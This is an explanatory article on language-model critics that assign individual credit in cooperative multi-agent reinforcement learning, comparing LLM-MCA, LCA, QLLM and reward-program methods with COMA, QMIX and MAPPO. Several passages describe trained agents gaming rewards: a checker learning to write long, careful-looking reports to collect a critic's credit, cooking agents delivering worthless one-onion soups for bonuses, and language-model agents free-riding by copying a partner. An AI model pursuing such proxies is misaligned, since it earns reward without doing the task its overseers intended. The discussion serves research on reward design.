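# Language-model critics as per-agent credit assigners in team reinforcement learning

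## What does a language-model critic add to the training of a team?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a number called the reward measures how well things went, and a learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs act together and receive a single team reward for their joint result. Warehouse robots might earn a point whenever a requested shelf reaches its workstation, and a team of language models might earn a point when the software it wrote passes a set of tests. In both cases the reward reflects everyone's work combined. Working out how much each member contributed is called the credit assignment problem, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, traces back to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

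One recent answer is to ask a large language model. The model reads the record of what the team did and judges each member's contribution, and a short program turns the judgment into an individual reward. A language model in this role is the critic. (Reinforcement learning papers also use "critic" for a network that learns to predict future reward. The name "learned value function" avoids the confusion.)

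### One reward for everybody

Each trained decision-maker in a team is an agent: a small neural network that steers a robot, say, or a language model with a job to do. Its policy is the rule, held in the network's weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. After an episode the learning algorithm changes the weights a little. In REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, each action contributes a change proportional to

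R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make a more likely, and R is the reward that followed. High reward strengthens whatever the agent did.

The same reward may be good in one situation and poor in another, so most working algorithms replace the reward R with the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than a reference level called the baseline. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write the advantage as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected reward after taking action a and V is the expected reward averaged over all the actions the policy might have taken. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

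Suppose a team has a planner, a coder and a checker that approves everything and so contributes nothing. The team receives a reward of 1 if the plan and the code are both right, and 0 otherwise. If the planner and the coder are each right half the time, independently, the team succeeds in a quarter of its episodes, so 1/4 is a natural baseline. Every agent then receives an advantage of +3/4 after a success and −1/4 after a failure. A planner with a perfect plan still receives −1/4 if the coder makes a mistake, and the checker's habits are strengthened or weakened according to how the other two did.

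These errors average out. A right plan meets right code half the time, so its average advantage is half of +3/4 plus half of −1/4, or +1/4. A wrong plan always gets −1/4. The checker's average is exactly zero. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) explains that, in general, a shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but every update also includes noise from the other agents' actions. The number of episodes needed to average out this noise rises steeply with the size of the team. If ten agents all have to be right and each is right half the time, a good action by one of them leads to success an average of once in 512 tries.

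Meanwhile a team can settle into bad habits. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a "lazy agent" problem, which they observed when they trained two agents as though they were one learner. Their illustration is a two-player soccer team with goals as the team reward. The weaker player's shots go badly, so the weaker player learns not to shoot, and never improves. (Accurate credit alone would not obviously cure this, since the bad shots really did hurt the team.)

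Language-model agents trained on a shared reward can also become idle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair in which one agent plans and monitors while the other carries out the reasoning, trained on one reward for the final answer. They blocked the model's attention to each step in turn and measured how much the next step changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less and often just summarised or copied its partner. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. The shared reward was one cause. Another was that the algorithm divided each episode's update by the number of turns, which favours the short exchanges that an idle partner produces. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem.

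*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also warns that a shared final reward can encourage free-riding. Several of the training methods listed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) still give every agent the same team reward.

Each agent in the example acts once, but real agents act many times, which makes assigning credit harder. One action out of fifty may have decided the result. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms, structural credit assignment for dividing the reward across agents and temporal credit assignment for dividing it across time.

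The temporal problem is severe for language-model agents. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts their episodes at ten to more than a hundred turns. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, runs several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and applies the result to every token of that attempt. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. A team has both problems at once, so a method that improves training may have solved either one.

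### Three ways to pay three agents

Suppose the team succeeds and the shared reward gives every agent 1. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's difference reward as the team reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. Without the planner or the coder, the team would fail and receive 0, so each of them gets 1 − 0 = 1. Without the checker, the team would still succeed, so the checker gets 1 − 1 = 0.

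The credits now add up to 2, although the team's reward was only 1, because the planner and the coder each receive the full value of a success that neither could have produced alone. Ben-Gal and Tong prove more generally that if agents ever interact, no fixed number per agent can make the value of every possible group equal the sum of its members' numbers. Here the planner and the coder are each worth 0 alone but 1 together.

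The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the agents could join the team one at a time. An agent's Shapley value is the average reward that its arrival adds. Three agents can join in six orders. The planner adds 1 whenever the coder is already there, which happens in three of the six, so the planner's Shapley value is 1/2. The coder's is also 1/2, by the same reasoning, and the checker's is 0 because it never adds anything.

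| Rule | Planner | Coder | Checker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

According to Zhang's survey, the Shapley value is the only rule whose credits sum to the total, treat equal contributors equally and give nothing to non-contributors. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) reports a real case much like the example. Two members of a language-model team made the same correct finding, and a third made only wrong claims. The team reward was the same for all three, while Shapley values split the credit for the finding between the two who made it and penalized each member for its own wrong claims.

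For training, an agent's credit only has to separate its better actions from its worse ones. Both Shapley values and difference rewards can do this. Shapley values also add up to the team's reward, but training does not need that property. The amount of computation matters more in practice. A difference reward takes one extra evaluation per agent, while exact Shapley values take one for every possible subset of the team, which is 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared the two in a language-model team and favoured difference rewards, partly because they need less computation and partly because approximate Shapley values spread the credit so widely that decisive turns stood out less.

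Neither rule identifies which agent was at fault when the team fails. Suppose the plan was right and the code was wrong. Removing any one agent still leaves a failed team, so every agent's difference reward is zero, and so is every agent's Shapley value.

### What people tried before

Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), does catch the coder. Instead of removing an agent, COMA compares its action with the other actions it might have taken, while everyone else's actions stay fixed:

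A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′_i) Q(s, u with u′_i in place of u_i)

Here u is the team's joint action, and the sum runs over agent i's possible actions, each weighted by its probability. In the failed episode, the coder would have been right half the time, so the coder's advantage is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. No other plan would have made up for the wrong code, so the planner's advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the checker's is also 0. After a success, the three advantages are +1/2, +1/2 and 0. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that the baseline both reduces noise and assigns credit here. A classical difference reward would need a simulator, an extra run for each agent, and a default action to replace the agent's own. COMA instead uses a learned value function, Q, to estimate the reward for joint actions that the team didn't try. The estimate is only as good as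 Q's training, and that training needs fresh episodes from the current policies and information about the whole environment.

That last requirement applies only during training, so it is less demanding than it looks. In the standard arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use the full state of the environment and every agent's actions while the agents learn, usually in a simulator. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own observations.

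Value decomposition uses the same arrangement but never computes a counterfactual. Each agent has its own value function, which scores its possible actions from what it can observe, and the algorithm learns how these individual values combine into a value for the team. In Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN), the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. The only training signal is the team reward, and errors in predicting it flow back through the sum to each agent's value function. But a sum cannot express "both or nothing". In the planner and coder example, the closest additive fit gives 3/4 when both are right, 1/4 when one is and −1/4 when neither is, where the true values are 1, 0 and 0. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the sum with a small network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, as long as raising an agent's value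 never lowers the team's. Each agent can then pick its own best action, and the joint choice is also the team's best. QMIX can represent "both or nothing", but it can only approximate tasks like "exactly one of us should go through the door", where whether going is good for one robot depends on what the other does at the same moment.

COMA, VDN and QMIX all learn to divide credit from the team reward itself, so they learn poorly when that reward is sparse. In a simulated warehouse, a robot has to find the right shelf, load it and carry it to a workstation before the team receives any reward. Until the first delivery, every recorded reward is zero, the learned values are close to zero for all actions, and comparing them doesn't show which action is better. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) reports that the best average return in a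 small warehouse with four robots was 1.16 for COMA, 0.80 for VDN and 0.30 for QMIX. MAPPO, which was not specifically designed to assign credit across agents, reached 49.42.

Part of that gap arises because VDN and QMIX trained for 4 million steps and the other two for 40 million. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports that QMIX learned nothing in 2 million steps with default settings, but does learn a two-robot version of the task with 20 million or more. On harder versions, with 40 million steps for every algorithm, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) again found QMIX and COMA near zero. With four robots in the smallest of these warehouses, MAPPO scored 17.1, and QPLEX, a later value-decomposition method, averaged 11.73 with enormous variation between runs. So sparse rewards make learning slow and unreliable but not impossible, even for value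 decomposition. MAPPO's success also suggests that dividing credit across agents is not always the bottleneck, and it makes MAPPO a stronger baseline than COMA for evaluating a language-model critic.

### The critic's recipe

Methods that use a language-model critic differ a good deal in detail, but most of them follow the same four steps.

1. Record the episode. The training software logs what each agent observed, what it did and what the team earned. For robots the log is a list of positions and moves. For language models it is messages, tool calls and their results.
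2. Prompt the critic. The log goes to a language model together with a text that explains the task, the format of the data, what to look for and how to answer.
3. Parse the verdict. A short program finds the numbers in the critic's answer, usually one per agent and often one per agent per time step, and rescales them. These numbers are the judged credits.
4. Update each agent. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains every agent on its own judged credit.

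Nagpal and colleagues' LLM-MCA, a method for games and simulated robot tasks, is a clear example. The prompt also includes warnings about two team mistakes, sending too few agents to a job and sending too many, and the critic's output includes a written explanation of its numbers. Every step has variations. Some critics rank situations instead of scoring actions. In *LangMARL* (2026), where each agent's policy is text, the credit stays in words, and steps 3 and 4 are replaced by rewriting the policy.

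A language-model critic mainly adds prior knowledge of the task. COMA's value function starts from random weights and has to learn the importance of shelves from the rewards. A language model that has read "deliver the requested shelves to the workstations" can credit a robot for picking up the right shelf in the first episode, long before any delivery. In the failed episode of the example, a competent critic could read the plan and the code, see that only the code was faulty, and mark down the coder alone, without an extra run of the environment or a learned value function. Nagpal and colleagues expect much of the early benefit to come from this prior knowledge, since the critic in effect invents sub-goals and rewards the agents for reaching them. They also note that current methods cannot make good use of such a prior, which gives their method an immediate advantage. When a critic beats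 QMIX, the comparison therefore also measures the benefit of knowing the task in advance.

The case for a critic is weaker when counterfactuals are easy to calculate. The older methods estimated them because resetting a physical environment is difficult or impossible, but *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that a team of language models can often be rerun from any point in its log.

Developers normally use the critic only during training, then discard it and deploy the agents alone. Unlike any single agent, the critic has access to the whole episode. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, with a language model in place of COMA's value function. The critic therefore adds no computation at deployment, but its mistakes have by then shaped the agents' weights, and no critic remains to detect them.

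The critic can also be wrong in a way that the shared reward cannot. The original aim was to maximise the expected team reward, but Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents instead maximise a surrogate, the expected sum of the critic's credits. Nothing in the four steps guarantees that the policies that collect the most credit also earn the most reward. Ben-Gal and Tong show that subtracting a baseline from the team reward keeps the average update pointing in the right direction, provided the baseline does not depend on the agent's own output. A judged credit has no such guarantee, because the critic scores that output directly. Zhang therefore classes judges as proxies for credit until someone has calibrated them against the effects of actually changing an action.

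Under the shared reward, the checker receives credit it did not earn, but that credit is as likely to reinforce one habit as another, so it cancels out over many episodes. If the critic instead gives the checker 0.2 whenever it writes a long, careful-looking report, the credit reinforces the same habit every time. The checker learns to write long reports, the team succeeds no more often than before, and more episodes only strengthen the habit.

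## How do language models assign credit in games and simulated robot tasks?

Methods differ in when they use the language model. In LLM-MCA, by Nagpal and colleagues, the model reads the team's logs throughout training and gives each agent a numerical score. In LCA (LLM-guided credit assignment), it compares a few thousand pairs of situations in advance, and a small network learns to imitate those comparisons. In QLLM and the reward programs of Urgun and Gungor, the model is used only to write a short program that assigns credit. Fewer calls to the model make training cheaper, but a rule fixed in advance cannot adapt to unforeseen behaviour.

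### Reading the log and writing down numbers

LLM-MCA's prompt has the usual three parts, which cover the rules, the data format and the critic's job, and adds a fourth that gives definitions with examples. In this part, Nagpal and colleagues define two team mistakes for the critic to look for: under-collaboration, when too few agents work on a job, and over-collaboration, when too many do. Their "agreement problem" is getting the right number of agents to commit to the same job. They expect a critic given these definitions to find the mistakes in the log and give less credit to the agents responsible. They did not run the method without the definitions, so nobody knows how much the definitions help.

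In its basic form, LLM-MCA sends the critic a new observation, action and team reward at every time step. This requires many calls, but the learning algorithm updates the agents in batches and needs no credits until a batch is complete. LLM-MCA can therefore put several whole episodes into one prompt and request a table of credits, with one number per agent per time step. Batching also gives the critic the outcome of an episode before it assigns credit for the early moves. A simple text search extracts the table from the critic's output.

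Written out, the surrogate that the agents maximise in place of the team reward is

E[ Σ_k Σ_i c_i,k ]

where c_i,k is the credit of agent i at time step k. Nagpal and colleagues describe their critic as decomposing the team reward, but nothing in this formula makes the credits add up to the team reward. This freedom lets the critic pay for sub-goals, which makes the reward denser, meaning that agents receive informative rewards more often.

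The critic's explanations showed that its credits often implied a division of labour. An agent that went to a different shelf from the one in this implied plan lost a lot of credit, but it couldn't observe the plan, and this made training unstable. The extended method, LLM-TACA, addresses this by making the plan explicit. The critic also outputs a task for each agent, usually a short list of integers, which the agent's network receives as an extra input. Because the critic is absent after deployment, the training software gradually replaces the tasks with zeros and switches off the matching input neurons more and more often, so that the agent learns to act without them. *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment with Pretrained Language Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method, SAMA, in which a language model splits the team's goal into subgoals and assigns them to the agents,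 and each agent's policy takes its subgoal as an input.

Nagpal and colleagues used Gemma-7B, a small open model, as the critic. Their agents learned with double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and can reuse old experience. They averaged every result over five training runs. In Level-Based Foraging, a grid world where agents must combine their strength to collect food, the best possible score is 1. Over seven versions of the task, the two critic methods, LLM-MCA and LLM-TACA, averaged 0.93 and 0.98, while MAPPO averaged 0.85 and QMIX 0.54. In Spaceworld, a new task, two robots carry mirror segments to a space telescope, and a collision ends the episode with a score of zero. Both critic methods scored the maximum of 10 in every run, while MAPPO averaged 6.0. The largest gap was in the simulated warehouse, where LLM-MCA averaged 13.3, LLM-TACA 24.1 and MAPPO 1.8.

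### One baseline, two very different scores

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* reports far better results for MAPPO on the same three warehouse tasks. The last two columns come from that benchmark.

| Task | LLM-MCA | LLM-TACA | MAPPO, Nagpal and colleagues | MAPPO, benchmark | IPPO, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest warehouse, 4 robots | 16.44 | 33.65 | 2.05 | 49.42 | 31.82 |
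| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 13.47 | 21.59 | 2.01 | 27.00 | 19.78 |
| Smallest warehouse, 2 robots | 10.12 | 17.13 | 1.43 | 21.16 | 20.22 |
| Average | 13.3 | 24.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 23.9 |

The published MAPPO score is higher than LLM-TACA's on all three tasks. Even IPPO, in which each agent learns separately from the shared reward without dividing credit, scores about the same as LLM-TACA on average.

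Nagpal and colleagues' low MAPPO scores in the warehouse may be due to short training. The benchmark trained MAPPO and IPPO for 40 million steps, ten times as many as QMIX, but Nagpal and colleagues do not state how many steps they used. If they trained every method for a few million, MAPPO stopped long before it had finished learning, and a low score would be expected. Their other baseline results fit this guess. Their QMIX scores in the warehouse (0.33, 0.12 and 0.14) are close to the published ones (0.30, 0.06 and 0.14), and their MAPPO scores in the easier foraging tasks are all within 0.05 of the published ones. Only their MAPPO scores in the warehouse are far off, lower by a factor of 13 to 24.

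Other possible causes are that the benchmark's agents shared a single network, which helps most when rewards are sparse, and that its scores come from the best checkpoint during training. Published MAPPO scores also vary widely. The later benchmark's score of 17.1 for four robots in the smallest warehouse is about a third of the earlier figure, though still eight times what Nagpal and colleagues obtained.

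The missing step count matters because a score of 24.1 after a few million steps would be a large gain in sample efficiency, while the same score after 40 million would be worse than ordinary MAPPO. Either way, these results do not show that a critic improves a team's final performance. The foraging results don't show this either, because MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO that Nagpal and colleagues left out, averages 0.97 on the same seven tasks in the benchmark.

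### Ranking instead of scoring

Even a person would find it hard to say whether a move deserves 0.3 or 0.5, but easier to say whether it helped. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents LCA, which is built around the easier question.

1. Describe the goal. The software records one episode that runs until the team finishes the task, and picks out the moments when the team reward was not zero. Moments with positive reward become landmarks to reach, and moments with negative reward become things to avoid.
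2. Relabel the state. To judge agent i, the software describes the situation with agent i as "ego" and everyone else as "teammate".
3. Rank. The language model sees the situation before and after one time step and decides whether ego's action helped the team. If it did, the later situation ranks higher.
4. Fit a scorer. A small network σ learns to give each relabelled situation a score that agrees with the rankings.
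5. Reward. At each step of training, the agent's reward is the new score minus the old one. If the agent stood still, the reward is 0.

The relabelling in step 2 divides the credit between agents. If one agent makes a good move while the other makes a bad one, a single ranking of the whole situation can only count that time step as progress or a setback for both. With relabelling, the same time step can rank as progress for one agent and as a setback for the other. Agents with interchangeable roles can share one scorer because their descriptions still differ.

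Some of the planning for teamwork comes from whoever wrote the prompt. In the Two-Switch task, two agents must press two switches to open a door. If each agent's right move depended on which switch the other seemed to be approaching, both could keep changing direction indefinitely. The prompt therefore includes an instruction to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team. In the Victim-Rubble task, one agent clears rubble and the other heals victims, and the prompt marks the pieces of rubble that block the only way to a victim.

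### From rankings to rewards

The scorer learns through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn two scores into a probability:

P(new state ranks higher) = S(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d = σ(new) − σ(old). Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the language model ranks the same pair many times, and a share p of the rankings favours the new state. The average loss on this pair is

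L(d) = −p ln S(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − S(d))

The derivative of S is S(1 − S), so the derivative of the loss simplifies to S(d) − p. It is zero when S(d) = p, and the second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. Solving for d gives

d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The best-fitting reward is therefore the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model prefers the new state. The reward is 0 when p = 0.5, about 0.4 when p = 0.6, about 2.2 when p = 0.9, and about −2.2 when p = 0.1.

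Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed this reward for this purpose, in a single-agent setting, in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. Earlier methods used the score as the reward, so an agent could collect a large reward for a step that the model could not judge as good or bad. Using the difference between scores means that the model has no influence on the reward in such cases.

The formula gives the best fit for a single pair, but the scorer has to give each state one score across all pairs, so it cannot fit rankings that go in a circle. If the model ranks each pair only once, as in LCA's main experiments, p is always 0 or 1 and the best-fitting difference is infinite. In practice the difference stays finite because training ends and the network gives similar scores to similar states. Scoring similar states alike also corrects some of the model's mistakes. In the easiest of the 2024 paper's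 three grid worlds, the language model Mixtral ranked 76% of pairs correctly, while the scorer trained on its rankings got 89% right. In the hardest, neither got more than 66% right. The share p measures only how consistent the model is, so if it ranks the wrong state higher nine times out of ten, the agent receives 2.2 for a mistake.

### Does the shaping theorem protect LCA?

Adding extra rewards to a task is called reward shaping, and it can easily change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that is always safe. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to the task reward

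F = γ Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left (if the final state has potential zero), and no policy can change where it starts. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. They also proved the converse: an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy look optimal, unless one knows more about the task. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, note that later work extended the guarantee to teams, where shaping of this form preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing alone.

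LCA's reward is a difference of scores, so it resembles potential-based shaping with σ as the potential. But the theorem applies to a reward added to the task reward, and LCA appears to use the difference as the whole reward, since its formula contains no team reward. With no task reward, every policy is optimal, so a guarantee to preserve the optimal policies is empty. If the agents received only a reward of the exact form above, all policies would earn the same total and the agents would have nothing to learn.

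They do learn something, because LCA leaves out γ in front of the new score. If an episode has T steps and s_t is the state after step t, the discounted rewards then add up to

γ^(T−1) σ(s_T) − σ(s_0) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) σ(s_t)

with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1. An agent maximises this by reaching states with high scores early and staying there. That is a sensible goal if the scorer gives the highest score to a finished task, and a poor one otherwise. So LCA depends on the quality of the rankings, and the theorem gives it no protection.

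The rule about standing still causes another problem, because an agent's score also depends on where its teammates are. If a teammate's move lowers ego's score by 1 while ego stands still, ego loses no reward. If ego can then raise the score by 1 again, it collects a reward, and the two agents can repeat this indefinitely without making progress. Lin and colleagues report no such loop, and their tasks may not allow one. A simple fix would be to restore the team reward and γ and drop the rule about standing still, so that the multi-agent version of the theorem applies.

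### What LCA achieved

Lin and colleagues trained their agents with IPPO, using three random seeds per condition. Their third task was Pistonball, in which five pistons move up and down to roll a ball to the left. The scorers needed only 4,400 ranked pairs for Two-Switch, 2,000 for each of the two agents in Victim-Rubble, and 1,000 for Pistonball.

With GPT-4o as the critic, the agents reached the best possible return in both grid worlds, within 250,000 steps in Two-Switch and 210,000 in Victim-Rubble. In Victim-Rubble they learned slightly faster than agents trained on rankings from a hand-written rule. The rule always sent the clearing agent to the blocking rubble first, even when it was standing next to another piece that it would have to come back for. A stronger model was not always a better critic. In Pistonball, two versions of Llama 3.1 taught the best policy within 18,000 steps,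 while GPT-4o seemed to have trouble with the physics and slowed training down. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, failed completely in Two-Switch. The larger one learned slowly there until Lin and colleagues had it rank every pair twice. (They also tested deliberately corrupted rankings, which belong with the discussion of critic errors.)

MAPPO, QMIX and VDN all performed much worse than LCA over the same number of steps, but the runs were very short. Lin and colleagues say that QMIX and VDN learn much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, and LCA's runs ended before then. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* allows 5 million steps for the group of tasks that includes Pistonball, nearly 280 times as many as LCA used. The experiments are good evidence that LCA learns quickly, but they do not show whether the older methods would have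 caught up with more training.

### Writing the rule once

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, replace QMIX's trained combining network with a formula whose details a language model fills in:

Q_team = Σ w_i(s) Q_i + b(s)

Here Q_i is agent i's own value estimate, and w_i(s) and b(s) are a weight and an offset that fixed code computes from the state s. One copy of the language model DeepSeek-R1, the coder, reads a description of the task and writes three candidate functions. A script runs them on sample data and returns any error messages for correction. An evaluator model then picks the best candidate and suggests improvements, and the coder tries again. This all happens before any agent starts training.

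For a task in which agents must spread out over landmarks without colliding, the resulting function divides 1 by each agent's distance to the nearest landmark, subtracts the agent's number of collisions, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, an agent that is 0.5 away from a landmark and has had no collisions scores 2, while an agent that is 1 away and has had one collision scores 0. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. An error in the team value flows back to each agent in proportion to its weight, so the first agent gets about seven times as much correction as the second. This weighting is debatable, since the agent that is farther away and colliding arguably has more to learn. A reader can spot the problem in the function's roughly twenty lines of code, which isn't possible with QMIX's network.

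Reading the code also shows where the knowledge comes from. One of the test tasks is a game in which two players earn the top payoff of 11 only if both choose the same particular action, and can lose 30 if just one of them does. The prompt names that action, and the generated function contains the whole payoff table and lowers the weight of any player who chose something else. A win in this game says little about credit assignment. In the football task, the function identifies players from entries that the prompt had marked as invalid. (In the standard format of that environment they do identify the active player, so the model probably remembered this from its own training.)

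QLLM did better than QMIX, COMA and three other methods in the navigation and football tasks, over five runs per task. Removing the evaluator lowered the score on one navigation task from 99.3 to 91.1.

Urgun and Gungor have a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write and revise programs that compute rewards. The programs take numbers describing positions, held objects and the contents of cooking pots, among other things, and return an extra reward for each agent at each step. Each agent also keeps its share of the team reward, so the original goal is still part of what it maximises. The final program was the one that led to the highest team return.

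One test used Forced Coordination, a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter divides the kitchen. One chef can reach the onions and the other can reach the pots, so the first has to pass onions across. Only a three-onion soup earns points. The game also gives bonuses for intermediate steps, but picking up any soup earns a bonus of 5, even if that soup will earn no points. The bonus for putting an onion in a pot goes entirely to the chef at the pots, so the chef who passed the onion gets nothing. Agents trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None of the soups earned points, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

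To find such faults, Urgun and Gungor wrote a diagnostic script that replays recorded situations and reports how much reward a program gives for a pointless action compared with standing still. The language model used the reports to repair the program. Penalising worthless soups stopped the agents from making them, but then they delivered nothing. When the supplier also received part of the onion bonus, the return in the trial run rose from 0 to 110.7. The revision that reached 128.7 included a further bonus for the supplier whenever the cook collected a correct soup.

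With five fresh seeds, the final program averaged 87.2. The same language model without the diagnostic script scored 37.3. A simpler hand-written reward, which gave the game's usual bonuses but split them equally between the chefs, scored 65.6. The final program's lead over this reward is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3.

A reward program can also be reused on tasks it wasn't written for. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol develop one reward program on three simulated battles, froze it, and used it to train new teams from scratch on two other battles, one of which Urgun had already looked at in pilot runs. The average win rate over ten seeds was 89.9%, compared with 51.0% using the environment's own bonuses. Developing the program took 155 calls to the language model, but the 20 training runs that followed needed none. Each run lasted about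 5 million steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so a critic like LLM-MCA's would have had to read roughly a million episodes.

Fixed code avoids the slowness of language models, which Nagpal and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. It also always gives the same credit for the same event, and researchers can test it on recorded episodes before any agent learns from it. However, it can only use what its author thought to measure, and it needs an environment that provides its state as clean numerical data. It also repeats the same mistake every time, as happened with the 386 one-onion soups.

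### Denser reward or better division?

LLM-MCA and LCA give agents useful rewards at almost every step instead of once in a while, and they give different agents different rewards. Either change could explain the faster learning. Comparing these methods with MAPPO trained on the plain team reward doesn't show how much each change contributes, because MAPPO has neither.

As a partial control, Lin and colleagues trained MAPPO with hand-written individual rewards, such as 1 point for the agent that presses a switch. These rewards divide credit among agents but are still rare, and LCA learned faster. This suggests that much of LCA's gain comes from denser rewards, although the two methods also used different learning algorithms.

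Urgun and Gungor's kitchen is more informative, because they varied who received the bonuses while keeping their total the same.

| Reward in Forced Coordination | Who receives the bonuses | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward only | No bonuses | 0.0 |
| Hand-written bonuses | Acting chef only | 0.4 |
| Hand-written bonuses | Both chefs equally | 65.6 |
| Language model's program | Tailored to each chef | 87.2 |

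Frequent bonuses are useless here if the wrong agent gets them. Urgun and Gungor confirmed this with the language model's program. It pays 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier when an onion goes into a pot. They gave all 6 to the cook instead, and the return again fell to 0.4, because the supplier stopped passing onions. (The effect appears only with learning algorithms that keep each agent's reward separate. One that adds the rewards together would not notice the change.)

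But the equal split in the third row is a frequent shared reward, not credit assignment, and it accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 65.6. The tailored program adds about 22 more, but that gain could be chance, and the program also differs in what it rewards. So bad individual credit did great harm in this task, and even good individual credit was at most modestly better than none. A critic that reads a log and rewards whoever visibly finished the job would make the same mistake as the game's own bonuses.

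QLLM's agents learn from the unchanged team reward, so denser rewards cannot explain its lead over QMIX. Better division of credit among the agents might explain the lead, but so might the knowledge in the prompt or having fewer weights to train.

Two controls would separate the effect of dense rewards from the effect of dividing credit among agents in LLM-MCA. The first would average the critic's credits over the team at each step and give every agent the same number, which keeps the rewards dense but removes the division. The second would accumulate each agent's credits and deliver them only when the team reward arrives, so the rewards would be divided but sparse. Both would require changing only a few lines of LLM-MCA's parser. The first control could be adapted to LCA by ranking the whole situation once, without the "ego" label, and giving every agent the resulting reward. Lin and colleagues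 argue that this would work badly, but they did not test it.

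## How do they assign credit when the agents are language models too?

In the games, an action was one small move, but a language-model agent acts by writing text or calling a tool, and one action can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments these models read and write. Zhang puts an episode of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Such episodes take minutes or even hours, so teams train on far fewer of them. One mathematics team described below trained on about 6,800 episodes, few enough for a critic to read them all, while each of Urgun's battle simulations used at least 50,000.

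The log is also easier to read, because the agents' messages are already in words. A critic can check whether the planner warned the coder about a problem and whether the coder took notice. But the actions are harder to judge, because the value of a search query, for example, depends on what the search returns. As Zhang points out, an action that looks bad afterwards may have been a poor decision, a reasonable decision by an agent that lacked information, or a sensible attempt to find something out.

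Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information to determine how much credit an action deserves, and Zhang gives a short proof of this. For example, suppose a coder restarts a server in half of its episodes, exactly when the server has hung. The log doesn't show whether it had hung, and every episode succeeds. In one world, a hung server ruins the tests and restarting a healthy one is harmless. Always restarting would succeed every time and never restarting would succeed half the time, so a restart is worth +1/2 on average. In another world, the tests run fine on a hung server but restarting a healthy one breaks them, so a restart is worth −1/2. Both worlds produce identical logs, so a critic that sees only the log has to rely on prior knowledge of servers.

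### Twelve proposals and one vote

*Enhancing Language Multi-Agent Learning with Multi-Agent Credit Re-Assignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains four agents to operate an Android phone together. The agents in its system, CollabUIAgents, have no fixed roles and all start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. At each step, every agent reads a description of the screen and messages from its teammates, then proposes an action such as tapping a button. The agents make twelve proposals over three rounds of discussion, and the phone carries out the most common one.

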